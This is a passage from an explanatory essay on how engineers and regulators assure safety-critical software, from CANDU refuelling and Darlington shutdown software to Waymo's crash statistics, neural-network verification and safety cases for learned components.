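At one Canadian station, the bridge that carries a refuelling machine moved while the machine was clamped to a channel. According to Nakagawa and Mansfield, this permanently bent the end fitting, the steel extension of the channel that the machine grips, and heavy water began to leak from the joint at 1,400 kg an hour. The machine stayed attached. Operators followed their normal procedures to shut the reactor down, cool it and lower its pressure, and within a few hours the leak had fallen to 8 kg an hour. No fuel failed, and very little radioactivity escaped through the ventilation stack, but the station had to replace the channel.

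This was almost certainly the accident of 23 January 1990 at unit 4 of Bruce A in Ontario. *Let the Facts Speak*, a chronology of nuclear incidents, cites the trade journal *Nucleonics Week* in reporting that all four brakes on the bridge suddenly released during refuelling. It adds that Canada's regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board (AECB), blamed "a long standing error" in the software that controlled the fuelling machine. This is a second-hand report of the AECB's finding. The link between the two accounts is an inference, but a strong one, because Nakagawa and Mansfield place their event at a station with several reactors and call it the only one of its type. The remedy they report, better interlocking in the computer control system, also fits a software fault.

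If the error was long-standing, the software had worked many times despite it. A CANDU 6 that refuels 14 channels a week makes more than 700 channel visits a year, and nearly all of them follow the same few paths through the program. AECL also required every new machine to complete ten uninterrupted refuelling sequences under computer control before it left the factory. Ten sequences could well expose a bad bearing or a leaking seal, but they would be unlikely to expose a software error that occurs only after an unusual combination of events.

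Laka Foundation's *Unit Shutdown Due to Heavy Water Leak at a Fuelling Machine* describes a leak with a more ordinary cause, a failed pipe fitting. Shortly after a machine opened a channel, heavy water began to escape at about 2 litres a second, more than five times the initial rate in the bridge accident. The unit was cold and depressurised within three hours, and the event was rated 0, the lowest level on the international scale. An engineer can see what is wrong with a broken fitting by comparing it with a sound one, whereas the faulty program in the bridge accident and its computer would have looked normal before the bridge moved.

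The location of an interlock also matters. If the same program both releases the brakes and checks that the machine is free to move, one error can corrupt both the command and the check. Better interlocking within the control computer reduces this risk but does not remove it. The CANDU 9 design that Arapakota and Xing describe gives stronger protection because its safety interlocks are in independent wiring, which does not run the faulty code.

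Even so, engineers could find the Bruce A error and correct it. They could also plan larger changes in detail, as they did for loading fuel from the opposite end of each channel. Gray explains in *Fuelling with Flow at Bruce 'A'* that the old arrangement risked a surge in power if a major coolant pipe failed. The new direction required new sequences for both machines, altered interlocks, and extra steps that sensed how hard the ram was pushing, so that a latch would close in the right place to support the fuel. Because the engineers knew which aspects of fuel handling differed from the old method, they were able to test all of them.

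### Darlington's shutdown software

A shutdown system has a harder job than a refuelling machine because it must work on the rare occasions when something else has failed. In the 1980s Ontario Hydro, the provincial power company, put the decision logic of both shutdown systems at its new Darlington station into software, which no Canadian nuclear plant had done before. Each system reads instruments around the reactor and stops the chain reaction if a measurement passes its limit. The two systems were separate and designed differently so that a single mistake would be less likely to disable both. Kelly's *Parnas Tables* gives their size as 7,000 lines of FORTRAN and 13,000 lines of Pascal, which is small by modern standards.

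The AECB was raising concerns by 1987. Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum (2011), in *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry*, recall that the developers had tested the software rigorously but had not written its requirements in enough detail. The regulator had never had to judge a computer-controlled safety system, and it turned to the computer scientist David Parnas for advice.

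In the usual kind of code inspection, reviewers read a program from beginning to end and paraphrase what it does. A McMaster University (2002) presentation on Parnas's approach objects that such paraphrases are informal, so two readers can agree on a sentence and still understand it differently. Parnas wanted mathematical descriptions instead, laid out as tables. Suppose a shutdown system must act when the pressure reaches 100 units, and must then keep its signal on until the pressure falls to 95, so that the signal does not flicker near the limit. (The numbers are invented.) The requirement would look like this:

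| Measured pressure | Shutdown signal |
|---|---|
| 100 or more | On |
| More than 95 but less than 100 | Same as before |
| 95 or less | Off |

Anyone can check that every possible pressure falls in exactly one row. If the programmer wrote "more than 100" where the requirement has "100 or more", a table worked out from the code would put a pressure of exactly 100 in the middle row, and someone comparing the two tables would see the difference at once. A test would reveal the error only if the tester tried exactly 100 while the signal was off.

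At Darlington, AECL and Ontario Hydro first wrote a mathematically precise description of how each shutdown system should behave. A team of analysts then worked through the code and produced a table for every subprogram. Each table expressed the outputs in terms of the inputs and, where necessary, their earlier values, without the code's many intermediate variables. A second, independent team compared these tables with the description. When a table differed from the description, the analysts had to find out whether the difference would change what the system did. Finally, the companies presented the results to the AECB in a walkthrough chaired by an independent consultant.

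The AECB was satisfied that the systems would work correctly and safely, and in 1990 it gave Darlington a provisional licence with conditions. *Lessons Learned from a Successful Implementation of Formal Methods* describes the process as "successful but painful". The plant had been ready to run, and Wassyng and colleagues call the delay "extremely costly". The AECB prohibited any change to the shutdown software, because the safety of a change would have been hard to judge without repeating the whole inspection. It also required Ontario Hydro to redesign the software within a few years.

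The inspection was useful, even though it ended in approval of software that had already passed its tests. Before the inspection, the regulator had a finished system and good test results but no way to judge whether the tests had covered enough. The inspection gave it grounds for confidence in the software, and it could check those grounds for itself. The inspection also revealed that nobody could safely change the program, a defect that no test would have shown.

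During the 1990s Ontario Hydro and AECL rebuilt the software with this in mind. Lawford and Wassyng report in *Formal Verification of Nuclear Systems* that both the requirements and the design relied heavily on tables. Engineers could therefore check the design against the requirements and then the code against the design, instead of making one enormous comparison between code and requirements. Designers listed the changes they expected and confined each to its own module. Every subprogram read its inputs, did its calculations and then set its outputs, which made its table easier to derive.

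The regulator's work became easier too. The AECB picked a slice of the software and followed it through instead of examining everything. The developers could not predict which slice it would choose, so they had to do all the work properly. Wassyng and colleagues consider the method very successful for the most part. They are hardly neutral, since they write of "our original approach", but they are frank about the cost of the first attempt and blame much of it on trying to verify software after it was finished.

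### Why the method needs readable code

Parnas, Asmis and Madey argue in *Assessment of safety-critical software in nuclear power plants* that software can be acceptable in many safety-critical uses if engineers can systematically compare its behaviour with the specification. This comparison requires a description of what the program does and another of what it should do, and both are hard to get for a learned component.

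In principle, someone could write a table for a neural network. Wassyng and colleagues note that code is a mathematical object as long as its language has a precise meaning that the compiler preserves. A trained network is a mathematical object too, but its size is a problem. In a common type of network, each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. For any one pattern of active and inactive units, the network reduces to a simple linear formula, so an exact table could have one row per pattern. A network of 100 units has up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10³⁰, and networks that process camera images are far larger.

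The second table is missing for a different reason. Nuclear engineers know the pressure at which a reactor must shut down, but nobody can list every arrangement of pixels that shows a pedestrian or a cystic duct. Burton and colleagues described this as the semantic gap, and a faster computer would not close it. Even if analysts had a complete table of the network's behaviour, they would have nothing to compare it against.

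The comparison has limits for ordinary software too. If the requirement gives the wrong pressure, code that matches it is still dangerous. The tables help somewhat, because nuclear engineers can read them and object to a wrong number, even if they could not have written the tables themselves.

A learned component would permanently have the same problem as Darlington's first software. The AECB prohibited changes to that software in 1990 because it could not tell how far the effects of a change would spread, and retraining a network such as SRT-H's raises that problem every time. Auditing part of the network would not work either, because examining its behaviour on a sample of inputs is a test and does not show the regulator that the developers handled the rest of the network in the same way.

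### Sizewell B and the separate backup

The same issue arose over Sizewell B, Britain's first large pressurised water reactor, while Darlington was under review. In June 1989, an MP asked about the wisdom of "relying solely" on computers to protect such reactors (Hansard, 1989). Michael Spicer, an energy minister, replied that Sizewell B would have a computer-based primary protection system for all faults and a secondary one without computers for "the less unlikely faults". The nuclear inspectorate would have to approve the arrangement before the reactor could run. The MP also asked about extending a new military software standard, then unfinished, to these reactors.

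Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each protection system fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed, a figure engineers call its probability of failure on demand. If a certain fault occurs once a year, one system would leave the reactor unprotected about once in 1,000 years. Two systems with independent failures would do so about once in a million years. If a fault occurs only once in 1,000 years, one system is enough to achieve the same million-year figure. It therefore makes sense to give common faults two defences and rare ones a single defence.

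The second system had to differ from the first because two copies of a program would share the same errors. The backup used no computers, so it could not contain a software error. This made the two systems less likely to fail together, although a mistaken assumption about the reactor could still affect both. The backup reduced reliance on the software but did not remove the need to assess it. Only the computer system protected the reactor against the rarest faults.

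British regulators have since formalised how they assess such software. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2008), a guide for the regulator's assessors, sets out a procedure with two separate "legs". The first, production excellence, concerns how well the developers controlled their work. The second, confidence building, is an independent check of the testing programme and of the finished software on the hardware that will run it. This check can include statistical testing, which treats the program as a sealed box, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it. Opaque software can still be tested statistically, but static analysis can reveal much less about it.

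### A safety case for a nuclear robot

*Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (Anderson and Dennis, 2023) applies the British approach to a system that uses artificial intelligence. It outlines a safety case for an imaginary robot boat that surveys a pond where spent fuel lies under more than 10 metres of water. The boat uses a learned image classifier to help it navigate. The Office for Nuclear Regulation and Sellafield Ltd, which runs Britain's largest nuclear site, commented on the outline. Several parts of it are placeholders because the boat is imaginary and has no test records.

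The work came out of the Robotics and AI for Nuclear (RAIN) hub and builds on a 2021 white paper, co-written by Dennis, that sets out principles for autonomous systems in hazardous places. In the pond case, Anderson and Dennis begin with the robot's particular task and location, because analysing the robot alone cannot establish what harm it might do there. They consider every hazard and then choose the simplest protection that works. They also insist that autonomy does not by itself call for extra protection, since using a learned navigator does not make a low-harm collision more harmful.

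The outline focuses on a collision with the pond or its contents. Anderson and Dennis estimate that this would expose someone to less than 2 millisieverts of radiation, roughly what many people receive from natural sources in a year. British law requires the operator to reduce even a small risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and Anderson and Dennis offer two ways to do so.

Method 1 surrounds the boat with whiskers. When a whisker touches something, it trips a small switch that cuts power to the propellers. The whiskers and switches do not depend on the navigation software, so an assessor can calculate how often they will fail without knowing how the classifier works. Anderson and Dennis are reasonably certain that a site could use this method now. Its drawback is that once the power is cut, the boat cannot back away or steer around the obstacle, even if its software has detected a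 clear route.

The navigator still has to be fairly good. If the boat constantly ran into things, the whiskers would wear out and the operator might start to ignore or disable them. Anderson and Dennis therefore want a minimal claim about how often the guard will have to act. Therac-25 operators illustrated the risk of frequent interruptions when they learned to press "proceed" after dozens of trivial stops.

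Method 2 makes the control system partly responsible for safety, so that the boat can take evasive action. A second sensor, such as an ultrasonic one, detects obstacles using conventional software. If either this sensor or the image classifier indicates a likely collision, a separate controller applies written rules to choose a response. A program called a model checker can search the situations those rules can produce for any in which the boat would break a safety requirement. Dennis's own framework runs this check on the actual code.

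Neither Dennis nor Anderson knew of a tool that could both check actual code in this way and handle deadlines, so a timer would watch the controller and stop the boat if it reacted too late. The existing tools were academic software that depended on Java, which is poorly suited to a safety-critical machine that must respond on time. Anderson and Dennis thought Method 2 was feasible in the medium term and saw a shortage of suitable languages and tools as the main obstacle.

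In Method 2, the safety claim depends on the conventional sensor and the written rules, and Anderson and Dennis consider it infeasible at present to place any claim on the image classifier. Suppose the sensor misses one obstacle in 1,000 and the classifier misses one in 50. If their errors were independent, together they would miss only one in 50,000, but the safety case could still rely only on the sensor's rate of one in 1,000. The classifier may therefore make the boat safer in practice without strengthening the safety case. It can also trigger an unnecessary manoeuvre, so the rules have to remain safe whatever it reports.

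Anderson and Dennis identify a gap where a site's operators want the autonomy itself to provide part of the protection. Better tools could close this gap for controllers made of written rules, but not for a learned component, because a model checker given the classifier would still need a definition of an obstacle in pixels. Method 1 therefore permits almost any navigator, however opaque, as long as stopping is safe and the guard does not act too often. Method 2 permits more useful behaviour but requires the part making the safety decision to be readable.

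Designers of refuelling machines have not yet had to make this choice. The published descriptions of CANDU refuelling show sequences, limits and interlocks that engineers wrote, and as far as is publicly known no refuelling machine uses a learned component. Routine work offers little reason to add one, since the bundles are all the same size and the channels do not move. The case might be stronger when something jams. Nakagawa and Mansfield note that the operator must then interpret the sensor readings and decide what to do, and a learned system might help with that. But while cutting the power makes a boat on a pond safe, it would not be enough for a refuelling machine, because one that stops on an open channel must still hold its seal and keep its fuel cool.

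## What testing and proof can show without understanding

Engineers can test a machine even if nobody understands how it works. They can run it many times, count the failures and work out what failure rates are consistent with the results. A few dozen trials will expose a robot that fails one time in five. But a reactor's shutdown system or a driverless car has to be so reliable that most series of tests will produce no failures, so the value of testing depends on how much a failure-free record shows about reliability.

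### What a clean record is worth

Suppose a machine fails each trial independently with probability p. The chance that it completes n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n trials without a failure, statisticians usually rule out any value of p for which this chance is below 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p gives the 95% upper limit on the failure rate, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n once n is more than a few dozen.

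SRT-H, the learned robot that clipped and cut on pig gallbladders, succeeded in all eight trials. That result puts the upper 95% confidence limit on its failure rate at 31%. A robot that failed in three operations out of ten would still have about a 6% chance of eight successes in a row. The table shows how many trials without a failure are needed to meet stricter targets, though the surgical target is invented.

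| Setting | Target failure rate | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical robot | 1 serious error in 300 operations | About 900 operations |
| Reactor protection | 1 failure in 10,000 demands | About 30,000 demands |
| Driverless car, matching human drivers | 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | About 275 million miles |
| Flight-critical software | 1 failure in a billion hours | About 3 billion hours |

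The driving figure of 275 million miles comes from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Accepting 50% confidence, as car makers sometimes do for components, would reduce the requirement to about 64 million miles, but few people would accept that level of confidence for a whole car. Even 275 million miles would be enough only if no one died during the test. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, rather than only show that it is below a limit, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same 100 cars about 400 years. Kalra and Paddock point out that the task gets harder as cars get safer, because there are fewer failures to count.

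The target in the last row is so strict because so many aircraft fly. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that meets it still has about a one in ten chance of suffering at least one such failure in 30 years, and that each aircraft has many critical systems. Butler and Finelli of NASA (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear in tests of a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

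Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by a different argument. On their analysis, an observer who has no prior opinion about a program and sees it run for some time without failing should give even odds that it will run for as long again without failing. A billion hours without failure would therefore justify only even odds on another billion.

Reactor protection is the easiest of the last three rows to test because its trials are short. A real emergency may come only once in years, but a simulated one might take a minute, so 30,000 of them would take three weeks. Butler and Finelli found that if a system receives one input a day in service and testers could feed it ten a second, they could test it against even a one-in-a-billion target in about 16 months. They did not think this would help much with real-time control, where a program typically handles ten or more inputs a second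 in normal use. The same limit applies to a driverless car's controller.

### When the trials mislead

All these figures assume that the trials resemble actual use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability depends on its surroundings, so the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. The SRT-H team excluded gallbladders in which the duct and artery cross. If one patient in ten had anatomy missing from the trials, and the robot failed on all of them, no number of successful trials on the other patients would reveal its 10% failure rate.

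The trials must also be independent. A tester might produce 30,000 simulated reactor emergencies by making 100 small variations on each of 300 scenarios. If the software either passes or fails all the variations on a scenario together, the tester has only 300 independent trials, and the upper limit is 1%, not 0.01%. Road miles have a similar weakness, because a thousand cars that run the same software and pass the same junction every day do not provide a thousand independent tests of how it handles junctions.

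Designers sometimes try to avoid the testing problem by combining several programs. As with the two protection systems at Sizewell B, the gain is very large if the failures are independent. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson that tested this assumption by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. Each version failed on 0.07% of the inputs on average, but the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard for everyone, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too. Neural networks trained on similar images probably share this weakness, since a pedestrian hidden by glare is hard for all of them to detect.

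Finally, the software must stay the same. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires that test evidence for a reliability claim come from the version the claim is about. Strictly, n returns to zero after an update. This applies even when the update only repairs a fault, because a repair can introduce a new one, and Littlewood and Strigini observe that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a system. They see no way to be sure of a repair except to run the software for a long time without the repair causing a failure.

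Waymo's driverless taxis had trouble of this kind in the autumn of 2025, when they were illegally passing stopped school buses. According to The Robot Report, the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 incidents, and in December Waymo announced a voluntary recall to change the software. School Transportation News' *Investigation into Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continues Following Latest Collision with Student* reported that the cars were still passing stopped buses in Austin after several attempts to fix the problem.

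Software updates make it especially hard to gather evidence about rare events. Waymo's driverless mileage rose from about 220 million at the end of March 2026 to 271 million at the end of June, or roughly 17 million miles a month. If the company released new software every month, each version would collect about 17 million miles. That would be plenty for assessing injuries, but even if there were no deaths, the upper limit on the death rate would be about 18 per 100 million miles, some 16 times the human rate.

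A system that learns while in use changes all the time. Alan Winfield, a robotics professor, argued in Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 1* (2017) that aircraft autopilots do not learn because certification assumes that a system will never change. Developers can avoid this problem by freezing a network before release, but the problem returns whenever they retrain the network.

Engineers have tried to apply evidence from earlier versions of a program to the current one with reliability growth models, which use the times between past failures to predict how reliable the program will be after the latest repair. The method works for modest reliability targets. In the data that Littlewood and Strigini give for one command and control program, the predicted time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold.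 Testing finds the frequent faults first and leaves the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli fitted a growth model to an experimental program and estimated that 23 faults would have to be removed before it met their target, and that finding the last of them would take 340,000 years.

Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied such models to 51 months of Waymo's test driving, during which the company repeatedly updated its software. They counted each time a human driver took over as a failure, and concluded that the models could help to plan tests, which is a much weaker claim than that a car is safe.

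### Ways to need fewer miles

Zhao and colleagues have a more ambitious reply to RAND. Kalra and Paddock's calculation leaves out what engineers know about a car before its first test drive. Bayesian statistics can include such knowledge, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate, and no assessor can honestly claim to have one. An assessor might instead have 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, to use an example from *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). Conservative Bayesian inference uses whichever prior distribution consistent with such a statement gives the least favourable answer.

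Suppose an assessor is 90% confident, before any road testing, that a car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. The least favourable prior consistent with this puts 90% of the probability at exactly a tenth of the human rate and the other 10% just above the human rate. The odds that the car is safer than a human driver therefore start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. Each mile without a death raises the odds slightly, and they reach 19 to 1 after about 76 million such miles, little more than a quarter of RAND's figure.

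The required mileage is lower because of the prior, the assessor's confidence before the test. With a prior of 80%, the requirement would be about 159 million miles, and with 50% it would be about 300 million, more than RAND's figure. With 95%, no test miles would be needed. The method is only as good as the reasons for that initial confidence. At Darlington, such reasons could come from reading the code. Opacity affects the prior, though not the mileage count, because an engineer who cannot read a learned controller has fewer good reasons to trust it before the test.

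A developer might point to past successes instead. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer with no other information should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes would give 92%, which is about what the 76-million-mile example needs. This reasoning requires that the new product resemble the old ones and that each of those met the target. No developer has ten driverless fleets with proven death rates. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* accepts that conservative Bayesian inference could make the testing feasible, but only where confidence is already relatively high.

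Developers can also use simulation, which produces miles quickly and hurts nobody, but this assumes that trials resemble use. If a car drove 10 billion simulated miles without killing anyone, the upper limit on its death rate in simulation would be 0.03 per 100 million miles, far below the human rate. But once in every 10 million miles, a real road might present something that the simulator never produces. If one in five of these events ended in a death, the car would kill two people per 100 million miles, nearly twice the human rate, and more simulated miles would not reveal it. Simulation is excellent for finding faults, but a developer who counts it as evidence of a low death rate must also use real miles to show how rarely reality departs from the simulator.

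The most successful reply has been to count something more common than deaths. Soon after the RAND report appeared, the safety engineer Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes, in a mailing-list message titled *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?* He argued that driverless cars will still have seat belts and airbags, which keep most crashes from killing anyone. About a million miles would then be enough, which 100 cars could cover in a year by driving 10,000 miles each. Kalra and Paddock themselves agree that a few million miles could show that injury and crash rates are acceptable, if the cars performed perfectly.

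Bishop's argument holds only if a crash is about as likely to be fatal when a computer is driving as when a person is. That may not be true, because a computer might avoid nearly all the minor collisions that people have and still make a rare, severe mistake that no person would make.

### Waymo's record

Waymo's cars have now driven enough miles to test much of this. The company reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Compared with human drivers over the same distance in those areas, it reports 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury, 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed, and 95% fewer that seriously injured or killed someone. The last figure means about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58.

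The most recent peer-reviewed paper that Waymo cites for these comparisons covers 56.7 million miles. Waymo's own researchers wrote it, and *Traffic Injury Prevention* published it in 2025. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out of Arguments* gives the paper's main results as 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, 92% fewer pedestrian crashes and 96% fewer crashes at intersections.

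The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, has made its own comparison. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports that driverless car companies must file with the federal government and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Of 736 crashes on public roads, they judged only 22% serious enough to count. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that this step was needed because companies had to report even trivial contacts from 2021 to 2024, the years studied, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. A 2025 amendment brought the companies' damage threshold closer to the one for human drivers.

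Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, close to Waymo's own figure, and the cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers. However, IIHS had to rely on Waymo for the mileage, and it could not calculate rates for other companies because they do not publish their mileage. Teoh and colleagues also warn that reading every crash report by hand will not be feasible as the fleets grow.

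The main criticisms of these comparisons concern the human baseline:

- **Who is driving.** Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones. Kalra and Paddock cite a federal figure that alcohol plays a part in 41% of fatal crashes. Removing 41% of the 58 expected serious crashes would still leave about 34, against Waymo's three.
- **Unreported crashes.** Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that, by a federal estimate, never reach the police. Without this adjustment, its advantage in injury crashes would fall from 82% to about 74%.
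- **Where and when.** The baseline excludes freeways and does not adjust for the time of day. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. The cities in the comparison also get no appreciable snow.
- **Empty cars.** Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that nearly half of the miles Waymo now drives in California carry no passenger. A car with nobody inside has fewer people to injure, whereas a human-driven car always contains at least a driver. This would flatter Waymo's injury figures, though it matters less for the IIHS count of all reportable crashes.

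Results vary more between cities than the totals suggest. IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 35% lower than human drivers' in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, though it had little data for Austin. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures use different measures, but the choice of baseline may also explain part of the gap. Waymo weights its baseline towards the districts where its cars drive most, and the injury rate it uses for human drivers in San Francisco is more than three times the rate it uses for Phoenix.

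Even allowing for these objections, Waymo's cars injure people much less often than human drivers do within the cars' operating domain, and researchers established this without anyone having to understand how the cars reach their decisions.

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo's 271.3 million miles are just short of the 275 million in the RAND calculation, but that calculation assumes no deaths, and NBC Bay Area has reported a fatal crash involving a driverless car. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, describes a later one. Fault does not matter here, because the human figure includes every death. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance. Even if Waymo had only one, the 95% upper limit would be about 1.7 deaths per 100 million miles, above the human rate of 1.09. Lowering that limit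 to the human rate would take about 435 million miles with only one death, even without accounting for the software updates.

Bishop's argument also cannot establish the death rate from the injury figures, because Waymo's cars do not crash in the same ways as people. Compared with human drivers, they have 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes, so the human ratio of deaths to injuries may not apply to them. The very low number of serious injuries is better evidence, since serious crashes are closer to fatal ones.

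All this evidence also came after the cars were on the road. Waymo says it uses other methods, including a safety case, to decide whether a new version is ready for release, and later uses the crash data to check those decisions.

### Proving something about a neural network

Formal verification can prove mathematically, before a system is released, that every input in a stated region leads to an acceptable output, whereas testing checks only a sample of possible inputs. This is possible even for a neural network that nobody can interpret, because the proof concerns only the network's arithmetic.

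A simple example is a network with two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1. One hidden unit calculates a − b and the other b − a, with any negative result replaced by zero, and the output is their sum. The safety requirement is that the output never exceeds 1.5. A quick check shows only that each unit can reach 1, so the sum could reach 2, and the proof fails. But the two units can never be positive together. The output is a − b when a is at least b, and b − a otherwise, so it is at most 1 in both cases. By checking these two cases separately, the verifier proves the requirement for all of the infinitely many possible inputs.

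Each additional unit can double the number of cases, so a verifier has to avoid examining most of them. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University published Reluplex, a method that splits a unit into cases only when the proof requires it. They applied it to an experimental version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers had trained 45 networks, each with 300 hidden units, to replace a very large table of advice. Each network took five numbers, including the distance to the other aircraft, its direction and the speeds of both, and chose between "clear of conflict" and four kinds of turn.

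Katz and colleagues proved that most of the networks would never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was approaching from straight ahead within a certain range of distances. A million tests without a failure would still be consistent with a failure rate of three in a million, whereas the proof rules out this error everywhere in the region it covers. They used the same method to check another requirement and found an input for which a network gave the wrong advice.

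Verifiers have improved greatly since then, and the best can now handle image-recognition networks with millions of parameters. For such networks, they usually prove local robustness, which means that the network will give one stored photograph the same label if every pixel becomes lighter or darker by up to a small, fixed amount.

This falls far short of proving that a car will recognise pedestrians. An engineer can write the ACAS Xu requirement down exactly because "straight ahead and approaching" is a range of numbers, but the semantic gap prevents anyone from doing the same for "this image contains a pedestrian". The verifier depends on a person to label the stored photograph, and its proof covers only images almost identical to that one. If the pedestrian takes half a step, the pixels along the edge of their coat may change by far more than the proof's limit. Burton and colleagues give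 an example of two frames that look the same to a human but that a network labels differently, and this could happen even if the network had passed a robustness proof on the first frame.

Even if a developer proved robustness around 10 million photographs, the car would still meet images outside the regions covered by the proofs. Finding out how often it gets those images wrong takes testing, to which the 3/n limit again applies.

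Even the ACAS Xu proofs do not cover faulty sensors. If the measured distance to the other aircraft is wrong, the network may give the advice the engineers proved it would give, and the aircraft may still collide. Littlewood and Strigini made the general point that proofs apply to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, not to the product in the world. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* quotes a similar warning from John Fox in 1993 that a proof is only as good as the specifier's ability to anticipate the conditions and hazards of actual use.

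Proof therefore suits some parts of a machine much better than others. In a modular driverless car, a learned planner resembles ACAS Xu in that it receives a list of objects with their positions and speeds. Engineers could try to prove that the planner never steers into a listed object, but they could not prove that the list is complete. An end-to-end network takes the image itself as input, so engineers cannot separate planning from perception in this way. The same problem applies to SRT-H's low-level policy.

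When engineers can write the requirement down, proof is easier to repeat than road testing. After retraining a network, they can run the verifier on the new version instead of waiting for the fleet to drive the same distance again.

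## Safety cases and run-time monitors

A safety case is the usual document for setting out what each proof or trial of a machine covers and arguing that together they are enough to allow it on the road or into an operating theatre. A regulator needs this argument because one proof or one series of clean trials is not enough to decide. A safety case can cover a component whose workings nobody can interpret, but its writers then need other evidence that the component does its job, or a reason to think that something else will limit the harm when it fails.

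### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "this robot is safe for patients". Evidence includes things like test results. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and it is easy to leave out. For example, SRT-H's eight successes on pig gallbladders are evidence, but using them to support a claim about patients requires an argument that dead pig organs resemble living people in the ways that matter.

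Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of symbols that Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*. Each claim is a "goal". Engineers divide a goal into smaller goals, using a "strategy" to explain each division, until a piece of evidence, called a "solution", can support a goal directly. The tree also records the context in which each goal applies and the assumptions behind it.

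Here is a small, invented safety case for a robot that clips and cuts the two tubes in a gallbladder removal. A learned vision component labels the tubes and counts the clips, and a few lines of ordinary code control when the scissors may close.

- Goal 1: The robot is acceptably safe when it clips and cuts the cystic duct and the cystic artery.
  - Context: planned keyhole operations on adults, with a surgeon at the table. "Acceptably safe" means at most one serious error in 300 operations.
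  - Assumption: the surgeon has exposed both tubes before the robot starts.
  - Strategy: consider each way in which the robot could seriously injure the patient.
- Goal 2: The robot does not make a dangerous cut.
  - Goal 2a: The scissors close only on a tube with the right label and three clips, and only between the second and third clips. Solution: inspection and proof of the code.
  - Goal 2b: The vision component gives a dangerously wrong label or clip count in at most one operation in 1,000. Solution: tests on recorded operations.
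- Goal 3: The instruments injure nearby organs in at most one operation in 1,000. Solution: tests of the limits on the robot's movement.
- Goal 4: A stop partway through seriously harms the patient in at most one operation in 1,000. Solution: trials in which the robot stops at every stage.

Goals 2b, 3 and 4 together allow three serious errors in 1,000 operations, just within the limit in Goal 1. By the 3/n rule, showing that Goal 2b is met would take about 3,000 operations without a dangerous error. A trial of that size would be hard to run with a whole robot, but developers can test the vision component on recordings of past operations without putting anyone at risk. They must then argue that recordings of surgeons at work resemble what the camera will show when the robot moves the instruments.

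For SRT-H, which has no separate rule for the scissors, all of Goal 2 would depend on tests of the complete robot.

### What replaces code inspection

At Darlington, analysts could compare the code with its requirements. For learned components, researchers at the University of York developed a six-stage method called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). Paterson and colleagues demonstrate it on a stop-sign detector for a driverless car.

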